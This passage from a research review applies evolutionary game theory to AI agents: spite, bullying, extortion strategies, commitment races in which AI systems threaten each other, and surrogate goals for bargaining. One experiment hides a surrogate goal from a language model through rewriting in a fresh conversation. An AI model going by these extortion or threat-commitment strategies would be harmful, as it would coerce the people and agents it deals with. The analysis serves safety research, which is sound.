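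The objection from Akdeniz and colleagues matters for copies of an AI agent that divide a task, since two copies that both do the whole job waste half their work. It matters less for effort games like the one used here, where altruism and morality lead to the same choice. They also doubt that the theory explains human morality, because people behave morally towards unrelated strangers and are unusually good at working out what others want.

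### Agents that choose their partners

Unlike the work discussed so far, *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* lets agents choose whom they meet. In its model, a pairing lasts only if neither partner wants to change its action and no two agents would both prefer to leave their partners for each other. Partners can agree to toss a coin to decide who does what.

Suppose two agents can each take or concede. If one takes and the other concedes, the taker gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both take, each gets 3, and if both concede, they get less than 10 between them. Selfish agents always take, so when two of them meet, each gets 3. Switching to another selfish partner wouldn't help, because that agent would also take.

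Agents that care only about the total have the opposite problem. They will concede every time to a partner that always takes, because the total is 10 whoever gets the 8, so they can end up with 2 while their partners get 8. Giving the partner's payoff a fixed partial weight doesn't solve the problem either, since for every such weight, another type does better in some game.

Two kinds of preference avoid both traps when types are visible. An efficiency-first agent wants the highest total and, among the outcomes that achieve it, the one that gives it the most. A parochial agent values the total only when dealing with its own type. With either preference, two agents of the same type can toss a coin for the better role and earn 5 each on average. An efficiency-first agent leaves any partner that gives it less, and a parochial agent leaves any partner of another type. Neither kind ever earns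 less on average than a competing type, whatever share of the population each has.

When types are hidden, only the parochial preference is sure to keep this advantage. Suppose an efficiency-first agent at the narrow bridge has a partner that always crosses, so it always waits and earns 2. It would earn an average of 3 with one of its own kind, because they would toss a coin. But only a share q of the agents that look like it are of its kind, and the rest always cross. With one of those, it earns 0 or 2 depending on the coin, an average of 1. Its expected payoff from leaving is therefore 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. If q is below one half, this is less than 2, so the agent stays with its present partner. A parochial agent gets no satisfaction from that partner, so it leaves for any chance of finding its own kind.

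This suggests that partner choice among AI agents could reward loyalty to one's own type more reliably than general goodwill. But *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* also describes a stable population of two equally common types, each of which cares about the total only when its partner is of the other type. The model assumes that agents lose nothing by searching for new partners. This is more plausible for software that can contact thousands of others than for people, but not for agents tied to one platform or a long contract.

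### When there are few competitors

Assortativity, s, can also be negative. In a population of N agents, a lone mutant never meets its own type, while each resident meets the mutant with probability 1/(N − 1). Subtracting the second probability from the first gives s = −1/(N − 1), which is negligible among a million agents but is −1/3 among four.

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the idea of evolutionary stability to such populations. When agents meet in random pairs, a lone mutant's action affects the residents' average payoff as well as its own, because one of the N − 1 residents is its partner. What matters for selection is whether the mutant comes out ahead. A stable type therefore acts as if it were maximising

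own payoff − (partner's payoff)/(N − 1).

This is spite, with α = −1/(N − 1), and it doesn't depend on anyone noticing it.

For example, the secret contract from the previous section lowered its user's profit from 100 to 91 and the rival's from 100 to 70. Suppose N firms compete in pairs, each pair in its own market, and less profitable firms copy more profitable ones. If one firm uses the contract, the other firms average 100 − 30/(N − 1). With four firms this average is 90, so the firm with the contract is ahead at 91 and others copy it. With five firms the average is 92.5, and the contract dies out.

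With only two firms, this process continues until each makes 15 units, the price has fallen to the cost of 10 and neither earns a profit. With four, each ends up making 11.25 units and earning about 84. Customers gain from the lower prices, but spite can also take forms that help nobody, such as sabotage. When N is 4, an agent that gives up 1 unit of its own payoff to destroy 4 of a partner's gets ahead of the average, because the other three lose 4/3 each on average.

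The same pressure encourages wasteful contests. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* studies competitors who decide whether to pay to enter a contest and how much effort to put in. In a finite population, evolutionarily stable competitors enter more often and put in more effort than competitors in a Nash equilibrium do. Together they can spend more than the prize is worth.

Spite is an advantage only if relative success determines which agents spread, as it may when a few AI developers compete for the same customers. A firm that only has to stay solvent gains nothing by falling from 100 to 91. If outsiders can enter the market, a firm that fights its rival also falls behind the entrants, which has the same effect as a larger N.

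Both forces can act on the same agents. *Evolution of preferences in structured populations* (Alger, Weibull and Lehmann, 2019) models small groups whose members seldom move. Neighbours tend to share a recent ancestor, which favours Kantian behaviour, but they also compete for the same places in the group. The stable preference combines self-interest, a Kantian concern and a weight on the neighbours' payoffs, which is negative when groups rarely fight one another and positive when they often do. Copies of an AI agent that compete for the same users would be in a similar position, since they are each other's most likely partners and closest rivals.

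### When one model advises both sides

In all these models, each agent acts for itself. But if many people follow the advice of the same AI model, the real player may be the AI model. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies a meta-game between a few language models that each advise many clients. The clients meet at random and play a base game as their language model tells them. Neither the clients nor the language models know which model advises the other client. Each language model tries to maximise the combined payoff of its clients.

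If each model advises players in only one role, for example one model for all buyers and another for all sellers, the outcomes are the Nash equilibria of the base game. New outcomes become possible when a model may be advising both sides of the same encounter, because it then takes into account how its clients affect each other.

In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get −2 each and two defectors get −4 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. One model advises 90% of the clients and the other advises 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large model tells all its clients to cooperate and the small model tells all its clients to defect. The large model's clients get 0.9·(−2) + 0.1·(−5) = −2.3 on average. The small model's clients mostly meet cooperators, so they average 0.9·0 + 0.1·(−4) = −0.4.

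The large model accepts this exploitation because its clients would do worse if it told them to defect. They would get −4, mostly because they would be defecting against each other. The small model's clients rarely meet each other, so it loses little by telling them to defect against everyone. With these payoffs, the arrangement is an equilibrium as long as the large model has more than 60% of the clients. Below that, the small model's clients meet each other often enough that it does better by telling those in one role to cooperate.

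Shaki and colleagues assume that clients never switch models. Clients who could switch would have good reason to leave a model that gets them −2.3 for one that gets them −0.4. The large model would then lose clients until its share fell to 60% and this form of cooperation broke down. Cooperation that is rational for a dominant model may therefore not survive competition for users.

In some games, a large share helps a model's clients. In one, three players each choose an option, and those in the majority split a prize. The larger model's clients do better because they usually form the majority. In another, ten players each choose a number, and a group wins only if exactly four players choose the same one. A model that advises four players gets them 12.25 each, one that advises five gets them just under 10 each, and one with a single client gets that client nothing.

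The large model cooperates because it makes one decision for all its clients. This avoids the question of whether separate copies, each deciding for itself, should cooperate because they will all decide alike. The model must also aim to benefit its clients as a group, since a model that gave each client the best advice for that client alone would tell them all to defect. Shaki and colleagues acknowledge that today's models typically aim to help each user individually, and they present their work as describing a possible future.

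Repetition changes what the small model can do without being punished. Shaki and colleagues prove a folk theorem, like those for repeated games and readable programs. If the models give enough weight to future payoffs, they can get arbitrarily close to any feasible outcome that gives each model more than it could secure while the others punished it. The strategies form only an approximate equilibrium, since a model might still gain a tiny amount by deviating.

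It is hard to know whom to punish, because the models can see that too many clients defected but not which model told them to. In the proof, the models take turns under review. The model under review occasionally gives all its clients in each role the same randomly chosen instruction, at times the others can't predict. If another model is cheating, its deviations will eventually coincide with one of these tests. The combined change will then be larger than the reviewed model could have caused alone, so that model is cleared and the review moves on to the next. If deviations are too frequent but never too large for the reviewed model to have caused, the others punish that model for a while.

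In the prisoner's dilemma with shares of 90% and 10%, the large model can guarantee itself −2.3 and the small one −4, so the models can sustain full cooperation, which gives each −2. The large model then gets 0.3 more than in a single round, and the small one gives up its advantage to avoid punishment. But the models could also sustain an arrangement in which the small model's clients cooperate only half the time, which would give the large model's clients −2.15 and the small model's about −1.18. The theorem does not determine which of these arrangements the models would settle on.

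## Does competition favour hard bargainers and extortioners?

An agent can gain by being generous to the right partners, but it can also gain by being known never to give way, because a sensible partner will then yield. Agents with a reputation for never giving way spread easily while they are rare. How far they spread depends largely on what happens when two of them meet.

### Bullies

Two selfish agents in the hawk-dove game earn 2/3 each on average, but an agent that visibly always plays hawk earns 4 from a selfish partner, who yields and gets 0. In 1995, the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Jörgen Weibull called this kind of strategy a bully. Alger and Weibull define a bully as a strategy that earns more against every best reply to it than that reply earns. The prisoner's dilemma has no such strategy. The best reply to a defector is to defect too, which gives both agents 1.

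Let bullies make up a share μ of a population whose other members are selfish. A bully gets −1 from another bully and 4 from a selfish agent, so it earns on average

4(1 − μ) − μ = 4 − 5μ.

A selfish agent gets nothing from bullies and 2/3 from other selfish agents, so it averages (2/3)(1 − μ), where μ is the bullies' share of the population. This equals the bullies' average when μ is 10/13, or about 77%. Bullies earn more than selfish agents below that share and less above it, so the population settles there. Everyone then earns 2/13, or about 0.15, compared with 2/3 before the bullies arrived. Fights break out in 62% of meetings, up from 44%.

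Bullies become rarer when fights do more damage. Suppose two hawks each lose 10 when they fight, instead of 1. Selfish agents then play hawk against each other only a sixth of the time and earn an average of 5/3 from these encounters. Bullies settle at 7/37 of the population, or about 19%, and the average payoff for everyone is about 1.35.

Bullies also do worse if they often meet their own kind. With an assortativity of 1/2, they make up only 5/13 of the population and everyone earns 7/13. With an assortativity above 2/3, bullies can't spread at all, because even a rare bully fights its copies too often.

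A bully that partners cannot recognise has no advantage and earns the same 2/3 as everyone else. If partners recognise a rare bully with probability p and otherwise treat it as selfish, it earns 4p + (2/3)(1 − p), which is more than 2/3 for any p above zero. Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, had to spot two-thirds of defectors to survive. Bluffing limits the bullies' advantage, because a selfish agent should yield to an apparent bully only if that partner will fight more than two-thirds of the time. Once more than a third of apparent bullies are bluffing doves, looking like a bully no longer helps.

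Bullies are weak because they fight one another, but an agent that can recognise its own type can avoid this. Suppose it plays dove with its own type and hawk against everyone else. It gets 4 from selfish agents and 2 from its copies, so its type takes over the population, and everyone then earns 2. The population stays peaceful as long as there is only one such type. If two equally large types play hawk against each other, their members average 0.5, and whichever type becomes larger earns more.

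### Dividing a prize

Hawk-dove allows only two moves, but bargainers can vary how much they ask for. In the Nash demand game, two agents each demand part of a prize without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the prize, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Suppose the prize is 10 and each agent has a fixed demand of 2.5, 5 or 7.5, which its partner can't see. A population in which everyone demands 5 is stable, because an agent that demanded 7.5 would get nothing and one that demanded 2.5 would get only 2.5. But a population in which one-third demand 2.5 and two-thirds demand 7.5 is also stable. Everyone in it earns 2.5 on average, half of what equal division would give them, and an agent that demanded 5 would earn only 1.67. Torsell reports in *Egalitarianism and Evolution* that in simulations by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in 1996,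 equal division evolved from a larger share of starting points than the unequal mixes did.

In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) models agents who can recognise each other's strategies. Obstinate agents make the same demand of everyone. Responsive agents take whatever an obstinate partner leaves and split the prize equally with one another. Selection favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the only lasting outcome is an equal split.

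Greedy agents fail in this model as long as enough fair obstinate agents refuse to deal with them. In a population of fair obstinate and responsive agents, everyone gets 5. A newcomer that demands 9 gets 9 from responsive agents and nothing from obstinate ones, so it averages more than 5 if responsive agents make up more than 5/9 of the population. If it demands everything, the threshold is one half.

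That protection can weaken, because nothing stops the share of responsive agents from growing by chance in a population where everyone gets 5. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, simulated 100 agents who copied more successful ones and occasionally switched to a random strategy. The agents quickly settled on equal shares and stayed there when all of them were obstinate, but equal division repeatedly collapsed when some could be responsive. In one run it lasted for more than 20,000 rounds, until a few agents began to demand the whole prize. They prospered at the expense of responsive agents and multiplied until almost every negotiation failed. Equal division took nearly 10,000 rounds to return.

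Fast imitation made these collapses shorter. In one set of runs, all agents changed strategy at the same time, every 50 rounds. When each copied the best of five randomly chosen agents, the average payoff was 0.297 of the prize, compared with 0.5 under equal division. When each copied the best of all 100, the average was 0.46.

Uncertainty about the size of the prize also allows greedy agents to survive. Ellingsen found that in a sufficiently noisy environment, flexible agents coexist with greedy, obstinate ones, and negotiations sometimes fail. This is probably because fixed demands work badly when the size of the prize is unknown, which gives an advantage to flexible agents, whom greedy agents can exploit.

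### How tough should a bargainer be?

Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, studied bargainers who exaggerate to themselves the minimum they need from a deal, and whose opponents can see this. They found that selection leads to moderate toughness of this kind in an important class of bargaining procedures.

*Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004) gives a numerical example in which a seller and a buyer each privately value an item at between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each names a price, and they trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If neither is biased, they trade 28% of the time and each gains 0.070 on average. If the seller overvalues the item by 0.1 and the buyer knows about this bias, some deals fall through, but the buyer offers more, so the seller gains 0.074 and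 the buyer 0.051. If the buyer becomes equally tough, each gains 0.054 and they trade only 18% of the time.

As with spite, each side gains by adopting a trait that leaves both worse off when both have it. But toughness stops rising at 0.1 here, because a tougher bargainer would lose too many deals. A seller with a bias of 0.3 would earn only 0.046 from a buyer with a bias of 0.1.

Rewarding agreement can make bargainers tougher. In the same example, a third party could pay each trader a bonus for every completed deal and recover the money through a fixed tax. If the traders had no biases, a bonus of 1/6 each would maximise total gains. But the bonus increases the surplus, which makes toughness more profitable, so the biases grow from 0.1 to 0.167 and the bonus must be 1/3 to achieve the same gains. Weaker property rights, such as joint ownership, reduce toughness.

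Whether toughness survives also depends on its visibility in other kinds of bargaining. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) finds that selection eliminates responders committed to refusing low offers if proposers can't see the commitment. In a two-stage version of the demand game, however, toughness survives, and agents can waste almost the whole prize.

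Bargainers can take longer to agree when they are unsure whether their opponent is inflexible. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) show that this uncertainty gives a flexible bargainer a reason to hold out for a while and pass as inflexible. The delay is inefficient, but it disappears as the probability of meeting a truly inflexible agent falls to zero.

Selection may keep that probability above zero. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, assume that rational bargainers' more sophisticated behaviour lowers their payoffs. However small this reduction, a stable population must include some agents that follow fixed rules. This resembles the earlier result that agents with fixed actions displace agents whose payoffs are reduced by working out their best replies. In the working-paper version, stable outcomes range from immediate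 agreement to the loss of everything there was to share. A population of AI negotiators might likewise keep some stubborn scripts that need little compute alongside models that reason about each deal.

### Fairness as a form of toughness

In Torsell's model, the competing agents differ in their preferences instead of having fixed demands. Each agent plays 50 rounds of the demand game with one partner, with possible demands of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. It doesn't know its partner's type, but it tracks the partner's past demands and chooses what seems best for the current round. Selfish agents care only about their own share. Fair-minded agents value their own share minus a quarter of the difference between the two shares. The table shows what each type earns over 50 rounds, where equal division from the start would give 250.

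| Average total for this agent | With a selfish partner | With a fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
| Fair-minded | 236 | 234 |

Fair-minded agents earn more than selfish ones with either kind of partner, so they take over. In simulations with 200 agents, they took over in 990 of 1,000 runs, and most of the exceptions began with very few fair-minded agents. Two fair-minded agents do well together because they settle on compatible demands after about three rounds, compared with six for two selfish agents.

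Fair-minded agents do well against selfish partners. About 90% of these pairs end up dividing the prize equally, while 7% settle on a split that favours the fair-minded agent and only 2% on one that favours the selfish agent. The fair-minded agent has the advantage because it dislikes unequal splits in either direction, so it will accept the small share only if it is nearly sure that its partner will demand the large one, whereas a selfish agent will accept the small share when it is less sure.

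Hidden preferences gave selfish agents the advantage in the models described earlier, but not in this one, because Torsell's selfish agents look only at the current round and ignore what their demands teach their partners. A selfish agent that planned ahead could imitate the fair-minded agent's stubbornness. Torsell also points out that the result covers only two types of agent and one game. A bully that always demanded 7.5 would still exploit mildly fair-minded agents, who subtract a quarter of the difference between the two shares. They value a share of 2.5 at 2.5 − 0.25·5 = 1.25 and prefer that to nothing. They would refuse if they subtracted more than half of the difference.

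### Extortion in repeated games

In a repeated game, an agent can commit to a way of responding instead of a fixed demand. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described rules for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that fix the relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Suppose mutual cooperation gives 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. An extortioner can ensure that

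own payoff − 1 = X·(partner's payoff − 1),

where X is greater than 1. For every point that the partner earns above the payoff from mutual defection, the extortioner earns X points.

To achieve this with X = 3, the extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. One suitable rule is to cooperate with these probabilities:

- 11/13 if both cooperated.
- 1/2 if only the extortioner cooperated.
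- 7/26 if only the partner cooperated.
- 0 if both defected.

Suppose the partner always cooperates, and let c be the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates. In the long run, c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), so c is 7/11. The extortioner earns 3·(7/11) + 5·(4/11) = 3.73 and the partner earns 3·(7/11) = 1.91. These payoffs exceed the mutual-defection payoff of 1 by 2.73 and 0.91, which matches the formula's ratio of three to one. The partner can't do better by cooperating less, so if it cares only about its own payoff, it always cooperates. If it refuses and always defects, both get 1. Refusal therefore reduces the partner's payoff by 0.91 and the extortioner's by 2.73, which makes a visible commitment to refuse a strong defence.

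When two extortioners meet, each one's payoff above 1 must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both get exactly 1. Extortioners therefore have the same weakness as bullies. In a large population of extortioners, an agent that always cooperates earns 1.91 while the extortioners earn 1 from each other, so cooperators can invade.

In 2013, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin studied the opposite kind of rule, which they called generous. A generous agent cooperates fully with a cooperator, but if payoffs fall below 3, it accepts the larger loss. For instance, it can keep its own shortfall from 3 at twice its partner's. Combining this rule with the extortioner's formula gives the following payoffs.

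| Average payoff to this agent | With an extortioner | With a generous partner |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 2.2 |
| Generous agent | 1.4 | 3 |

The extortioner outscores the generous agent whenever they meet, but generosity spreads in a large population. A rare generous agent earns 1.4 when the extortioners around it earn 1, while a rare extortioner earns 2.2 when the generous agents around it earn 3. Stewart and Plotkin found that, in all but the smallest populations, generous rules resist replacement and can displace uncooperative rules from the same mathematical family.

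Beating one's partner matters more in very small populations, as it did for spite. With three agents, a lone generous agent earns 1.4 while the two extortioners average 1.6, so extortion persists. With five, the extortioners average only 1.3, less than the generous agent earns.

Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund similarly found in 2013 that extortion doesn't last in reasonably large populations but can help cooperation get started. An extortioner earns as much as a defector when the two meet, so it can enter a population of defectors by chance. Unlike defectors, it also rewards partners who cooperate.

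Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion does best when two populations interact and one evolves more slowly than the other. The faster population adapts to the extortioners by cooperating, which leaves the slower one with no reason to change. Extortioners from the slower population also never meet each other, so they avoid the main disadvantage of extortion. A similar case might arise if a company rarely changed its negotiating agent while its customers' agents adapted quickly. An extortioner has the same kind of advantage over a partner that learns during the game.

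### Racing to commit

Bullies in an evolving population arise by mutation, but an AI system or its owner can create one deliberately. In Chicken, a game like hawk-dove in which two drivers race towards each other, a driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel first. Clifton warns that AI systems or their overseers may likewise hurry to commit themselves, for example to carrying out a threat if the other side doesn't meet their demands. Daniel Kokotajlo, who named this problem the commitment race in 2019, argued that an agent may want to commit before thinking carefully about its opponent, because discovering that the opponent had already committed would give it a reason to yield.

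A small calculation shows how a race can hurt both sides. Suppose two agents in the original hawk-dove game both try to commit to hawk at the first opportunity. With probability v, one of them finishes early enough for the other to see the commitment and yield. Each is equally likely to be the winner, so they average 2 in this case. Otherwise both commit and fight, for −1 each. On average, each earns

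2v − (1 − v) = 3v − 1.

With v = 1/2, each agent gets 0.5 when both race. An agent that stays out gets 0 because it must yield to the other's commitment, so racing is each agent's best reply, but both would get 2/3 if neither could commit. If v is above 5/9, they do better with the race than without it, because the race mostly decides who yields.

Clifton notes that transparency can make incompatible commitments either less or more likely. A country that monitors its rival closely may notice the rival building a doomsday device and avoid making an incompatible commitment. But the rival has less reason to build the device if nobody can see it. Transparency helps when it lets a country learn about a rival's commitment before making its own, but being able to display a finished commitment gives each country a reason to race to commit first.

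Agents can reduce the danger by making their commitments conditional. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé propose a way to do this for programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default way of bargaining, which may be aggressive, and a renegotiation clause that takes effect only if the other program has one too. If their default choices would lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs replace it with one that is at least as good for both.

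The outcome that agents choose to replace fights with can change how they bargain. Suppose two programs agree to replace every fight with mutual dove play, for 2 each. A program that would have yielded to a hawk and got 0 can now play hawk too and get 2. The first hawk then gets 2 instead of 4, so its owner may refuse the agreement. To avoid this, the agreement has to improve outcomes without changing the agents' reasons for yielding or standing firm.

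### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, leave threats as effective as before but make them harmless when carried out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob makes the AI agent that acts for him care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now put the same pressure on the agent by threatening to burn her money. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out that threat, Bob is unharmed.

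In the earlier threat example, a target that gives in loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, which harms the target by 10 and the threatener by 2. A target that gives in 80% of the time therefore loses 0.8·5 + 0.2·10 = 6 on average. With a surrogate goal it loses 0.8·5 = 4, because the threats it refuses no longer harm it. The threatener gains 0.8·5 − 0.2·2 = 3.6 on average with or without the surrogate goal.

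Bob could instead make his agent refuse all threats, but Alice would then lose her bargaining power and might respond with a commitment of her own. A surrogate goal leaves her bargaining power intact. It also doesn't require Bob to judge how strong her position is, as he would have to if he offered to pay her to leave him alone.

The agent's surrogate goal has to be credible, since Bob would gain by pretending that the agent cares about burnt money and then ignoring threats to burn it. Alice also has no reason to switch from the original threat to the harmless one if the agent responds equally to both. Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this might backfire against a threatener who hadn't noticed the surrogate goal.

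The proposal also assumes that Alice gains nothing from the harm itself. If she and Bob are close rivals and only relative success matters, she benefits when her advertisements damage his business. Burning money would then be a poor substitute for the advertisements. Surrogate goals may therefore work worst among a few direct competitors, where selection already favours spite.

To test whether language models can adopt surrogate goals, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. A successful method would make the model give in equally often to both. Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked much worse than fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of the desired responses, or a three-step procedure:

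1. The model decides whether the message contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. In a fresh conversation, the model responds to the rewritten message.

The last step hides the surrogate goal from the model, which might otherwise refuse because it knows the threat is harmless. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure matched the two responses about equally well, but the three-step procedure had fewer side effects because it leaves messages without surrogate threats unchanged.

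In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as serious ones, so the researchers had to add instructions to prevent this. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The scenarios tested only how targets respond, not whether threateners would switch to the harmless threat.

### Safe Pareto improvements

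A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals into safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every party at least as well off however the original game would have gone. Two bargainers who each expect the other to yield won't agree to toss a coin for the prize, because each expects to do better without the toss. They can still agree to a change that improves every possible outcome for both.

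In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), players can replace a dangerous game with a symbolic one and bind themselves to act according to its result. The symbolic game's payoffs must be rescaled versions of the original ones, so that the players' incentives stay the same, and no outcome may be worse for anyone.

In one version, two agents in the hawk-dove game could first sell a contract to an outsider and share the proceeds. Each agent then writes "hawk" or "dove" on a slip of paper, and they reveal the slips together. If at least one slip says "dove", they act as written. If both say "hawk", they both play dove and get 2 each, but each then pays 3 to the contract's holder. Not counting the proceeds, that leaves each with −1, the same as if they had fought.

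The contract pays 6 when both agents write "hawk". If selfish agents write "hawk" two-thirds of the time, this happens in 4/9 of games, so the contract is worth 2.67. At that price, each agent receives 1.33 in advance and averages 2/3 from the game, for a total of 2. The agents get the efficient payoff without agreeing on who should yield.

This arrangement makes bullies harmless without removing them. With bullies at 10/13 of the population, both slips would read "hawk" in 8/13 of games. If outsiders couldn't tell the types apart, they would pay up to 3.69 for each contract, and every agent would average 2 instead of 2/13. Bullies and selfish agents would gain equally, so their shares wouldn't change. If outsiders could recognise bullies, they would pay 6 for a contract between two of them. Bullies would then earn 2 from each other and take over the population without ever fighting.

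The scheme works only if the agents can bind themselves jointly and can't make other commitments before the sale, since they could raise the price by committing to write "hawk". The buyer must also have no influence on how the agents play, and the agents must not learn the price until after they play, because it would reveal how likely the buyer thinks a clash is.

Without an outsider, improvements can be harder to find. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that payments between the players alone can't improve a symmetric version of Chicken. If one driver values winning slightly more than the other, an improvement becomes possible, but in their example only that driver benefits. That driver's payoff from a crash rises from −9 to −6, while the other's stays at −9. In tests on randomly generated two-player games, allowing payments made improvements larger and more common. *Choosing What Game to Play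 without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) continues this work by studying how to infer which games are safe improvements on others.

When several improvements are available, the players may disagree about which to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tends to make this disagreement harder to resolve, because the players can then divide the gains in more ways. Each player might race to commit to the improvement it prefers. If neither gives way, they return to the original game and its dangers.

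## Which learning algorithm would an agent choose if its rivals choose too?

Most of the bargainers and extortioners described so far follow a fixed strategy. An agent that meets the same partners thousands of times can learn from the results, and whoever builds it must choose its learning algorithm. The agent's gains from learning depend on how its partners learn, so this choice is a meta-game too.

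### A payoff table for learning algorithms

The payoffs of this meta-game depend on a long series of adjustments by both sides, so researchers usually estimate them by simulation. They pair each algorithm with itself and with every other, and let each pair play and learn for a set time. They repeat this from many random starting points and enter the average payoffs in a table. The tests used for hawks and doves then apply to this table. But the payoffs depend on how long the algorithms play, since one that loses money in its first week may be ahead after a year.

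Researchers who study learning in games often ask only whether agents that all use a certain algorithm will reach an equilibrium of the base game. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) points out that one of those agents might still do better with a different algorithm. The paper builds on the concept of a learning equilibrium, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Suppose agents will play one game repeatedly but don't all know which of several possible games it is. Their algorithms form a learning equilibrium if, in every one of those games, no agent could raise its long-run average payoff by switching to another algorithm.

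In one example, two agents play one of two prisoner's dilemmas, and only one agent knows which. In both games, each agent gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but the move that means cooperation in one game means defection in the other. Each agent also has a third move that leaves the other with at most 1. The proposed algorithm alternates between the two ordinary moves, which gives each agent an average of 3 in either game. If the payoffs depart from this pattern, it plays the third move forever, so an agent that deviates averages at most 1.

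A single mistake in the first round would trigger the punishment permanently. Ashlagi and colleagues therefore look for algorithms that remain in equilibrium after any finite sequence of mistakes, and find a family of them for repeated auctions.

### Selfish learners and team learners

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) let two learning rules compete. A learner's strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. At each step, the learner tries a small random change to its strategy. A selfish learner keeps the change if its own payoff rises.

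The rival rule, fairness-mediated team learning, has two goals, which are to raise the players' total payoff and to narrow the gap between them. At each step it judges the change by one of these goals. It uses the total with probability

exp(−d²/(2σ²)),

where d is the present gap and σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. With σ = 0.1, a team learner always works on the total when payoffs are equal. It does so 61% of the time when they differ by 0.1, and hardly ever when they differ by 0.3.

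In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in about 6% of runs. Most of the other runs ended in mutual defection. When at least one of the two was a team learner, most pairs ended up cooperating.

Suppose a team learner and a selfish learner both start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the team learner tries to raise the total payoff and begins to cooperate occasionally, at some loss to itself. By cooperating conditionally, it can make cooperation profitable for the selfish learner, which then cooperates more too. If the selfish learner gets too far ahead, the team learner switches to closing the gap. Both goals are necessary, because in further simulations, learners that tried only to raise the total tended to cooperate with partners who defected, and learners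 that tried only to close the gap ended up with equal but low payoffs.

In every game that McAvoy and colleagues studied, a selfish learner earned at least as much as the team learner it was paired with. Selection can still eliminate selfish learners, because a rare team learner may earn more from selfish partners than those partners earn from one another. In one game where the players do best by taking turns, two selfish learners almost always got 1 each, while a selfish learner and a team learner almost always got 1.25 each.

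The result depends on how long agents can learn before selection acts. In the prisoner's dilemma above, selfish learning won if learners had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies. With somewhat more chances, whichever rule was already common could resist the other. With more than about 60, team learning took over whatever its starting share. A developer who compared agents after a short trial would therefore tend to pick the selfish ones.

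With enough time, team learning also took over in the stag hunt and in hawk-dove games where two doves have a higher combined payoff than a hawk and a dove. Selfish learning could survive in hawk-dove games where a hawk and a dove have the higher combined payoff. Two selfish learners tend to reach the highest total in those games anyway, though one may get most of it. Selection depends on average payoffs, so an unequal split doesn't put a rule at a disadvantage.

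Only two rules competed. McAvoy and colleagues tuned σ to each game, although a single value of 0.25 gave similar results. A team learner must also know whether a change helps or hurts its partner. A partner that hid part of its payoff could appear to earn less than it did, and the team learner might then let it take more.

Team learners do resist extortion. In simulations against a fixed extortioner, selfish learners came to cooperate fully, but team learners did not. McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people played 60 rounds against a program without knowing what it was. In the last three rounds, people cooperated 85% of the time against a generous program and 33% of the time against an extortioner, although cooperating was equally profitable in both cases.

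Selfish learners can sometimes manage without a concern for fairness. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied agents that learn by reinforcement and multiply each later round's payoff by a further factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. If cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, two such agents can sustain cooperation when

γ > c/(b − c).

They do this with a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after rounds in which both agents made the same move and defects otherwise. An agent that defects gains c immediately, but both agents then defect for a round, and it loses b − c.

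With b = 3 and c = 1, γ must be above 1/2. With b = 2, as in the 6% result, it would have to be above 1, which is impossible. A strategy that never cooperates again after a partner defects needs only γ > c/b, but the learners' experimental moves can disrupt it. Geng and colleagues also found that agents could escape from mutual defection by chance, and did so sooner when they updated after fewer rounds. Their condition on γ shows which behaviour can last once both agents use the same kind of algorithm, but not whether either would gain by choosing a different one.

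### Leading a no-regret learner

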